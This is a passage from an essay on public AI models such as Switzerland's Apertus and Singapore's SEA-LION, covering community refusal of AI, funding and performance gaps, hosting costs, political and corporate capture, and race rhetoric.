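Refusing AI can work when people have bargaining power. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their new contract bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and from crediting it as a writer, but allows a writer to use it if the studio agrees.

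Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, developed speech recognition for te reo Māori using recordings from the community. In 2018 it asked speakers of the language to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours. The broadcaster declined to give the recordings to large technology companies. OpenAI later released a speech model trained on more than a thousand hours of Māori from other sources. The community kept control of its recordings and its tool, but its refusal could not stop others from building speech models for the language.

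### Hidden, underfunded or worse?

Talk of inevitability has mostly not kept officials from considering public AI. Switzerland, Singapore, Spain and the EU have all funded it, and the Trump administration supports a public research service while calling AI a race.

The simplest rival explanation is that public projects lack money. This fits NAIRR and CalCompute well but Apertus only in part. Lu and colleagues report that Meta needed about 6.4 million chip-hours to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, close to the figure for Apertus. DeepSeek reported only 2.8 million for its V3 model, which has almost ten times as many parameters. Extra computing power for the final run might therefore not have closed the gap. Part of the gap comes from openness itself. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national programme behind the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that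 truly open-source developers probably can't use certain data, which weakens their models. Experience matters too, since Lu and colleagues say that early design mistakes hold back a team training its first large model.

Liip's staff tested Apertus and found it not good enough before the company decided against using it for clients, so that decision was not foreclosure. People can also dismiss an alternative by testing it for the wrong purpose. A migration office that needs private translation gains little from a model that is excellent at mathematics, and a buyer who looks only at general rankings may never try the model that suits the job.

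Tools that support workers have a different problem, since employers choose them but workers gain or lose from the choice. Scientist AI is mostly untested. The argument that inevitability talk hides an option is strongest for refusing AI, because refusal offers no product to compare and nobody is selling it. When a university makes AI competence a graduation requirement, a student who doesn't want to use AI has no way to register that objection.

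A researcher could use purchasing records to compare agencies that must write down why they rejected an open model, or the option of buying no system, with agencies that need not. If the first group chose those options much more often, habit or the way people talk about AI was probably keeping the other agencies from considering them. If the choices barely differed, cost and performance would better explain why agencies pass over these options.

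### Running costs, politics and the race

Even a good public model needs money every year, because commercial companies often replace their models within months and users drift away from old ones. A public developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from it. The Public AI Network cites Sweden's GPT-SW3, whose makers depended on outside funding while the companies that hosted such models could profit. The network suggests charging transparent fees that cover costs, or subsidising users who can't pay.

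Whether a government saves money by running its own AI model depends on how much it uses the model. If hosting costs $300,000 a year and a commercial service charges $3 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), the two cost the same at 100 billion tokens a year. An administration whose 5,000 employees each use 50,000 tokens on 220 working days would use 55 billion tokens and pay the company only $165,000. With 10,000 such employees it would pay $330,000, so running its own model would be cheaper. A migration office may reasonably pay more to keep its files in-house. New York City, by contrast, spent more than $600,000 on a chatbot that gave unreliable legal advice, and later shut it down, according to Lu and colleagues.

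Public money also has other uses. The Swiss AI Initiative promised more than ten million chip-hours for models in science, education, robotics, health and sustainability, and one version of Apertus used about six million. Lavrovsky concedes that some people disagree with how the initiative allocates its computers.

Political capture is a bigger worry. A government that controls a widely used model could make it avoid awkward history or flatter the ruling party. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Common Voice, lists too much dependence on governments among the main risks of public AI, and wants a mix of public, civic and commercial developers. Brandon Jackson, a Public AI Network author, has proposed a British AI corporation modelled on the BBC. A charter would give the corporation some independence, but ministers can still influence a broadcaster whose budget they set. Publishing the data and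 code offers more protection. If a government tampered with Apertus, outsiders could compare the new version with the old one and keep using the old one.

Companies can capture public AI as well. The network predicted that private providers would adopt the label while trying to remain gatekeepers, so it insists on all three criteria. Apertus also relies on private suppliers. In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), its engineers called the help of Nvidia and the computer maker HPE "instrumental".

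Public AI projects also use the race language they are supposed to replace. Sieker and colleagues advise governments to stay out of the AI race and treat AI as a normal technology, but they also want at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best commercial systems. These aims conflict, because a public model can stay close to those systems only by improving as fast as they do. If the cost of keeping up grew 2.5-fold each year, a model that cost $50 million now would cost about $780 million in three years.

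The language of rivalry may be what wins funding for public AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the 2025 Paris summit that the AI race was far from over, and announced plans for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) presents public AI partly as a remedy for Europe's dependence on foreign companies, and researchers at Vanderbilt University have made a national security case for it. These arguments may bring a public model sooner, but a government that funds one to beat a rival has a reason to skip consultation and safety work when the rival speeds up.

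Singapore has taken a cheaper approach. Its developers first trained small models from scratch to learn how, then switched to adapting models that others had released. Adapting one with 70 billion parameters took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly 1 per cent of what Apertus needed. They later switched to models with 27 billion parameters because users in the region found smaller models cheaper to run. They have since adapted Apertus too.
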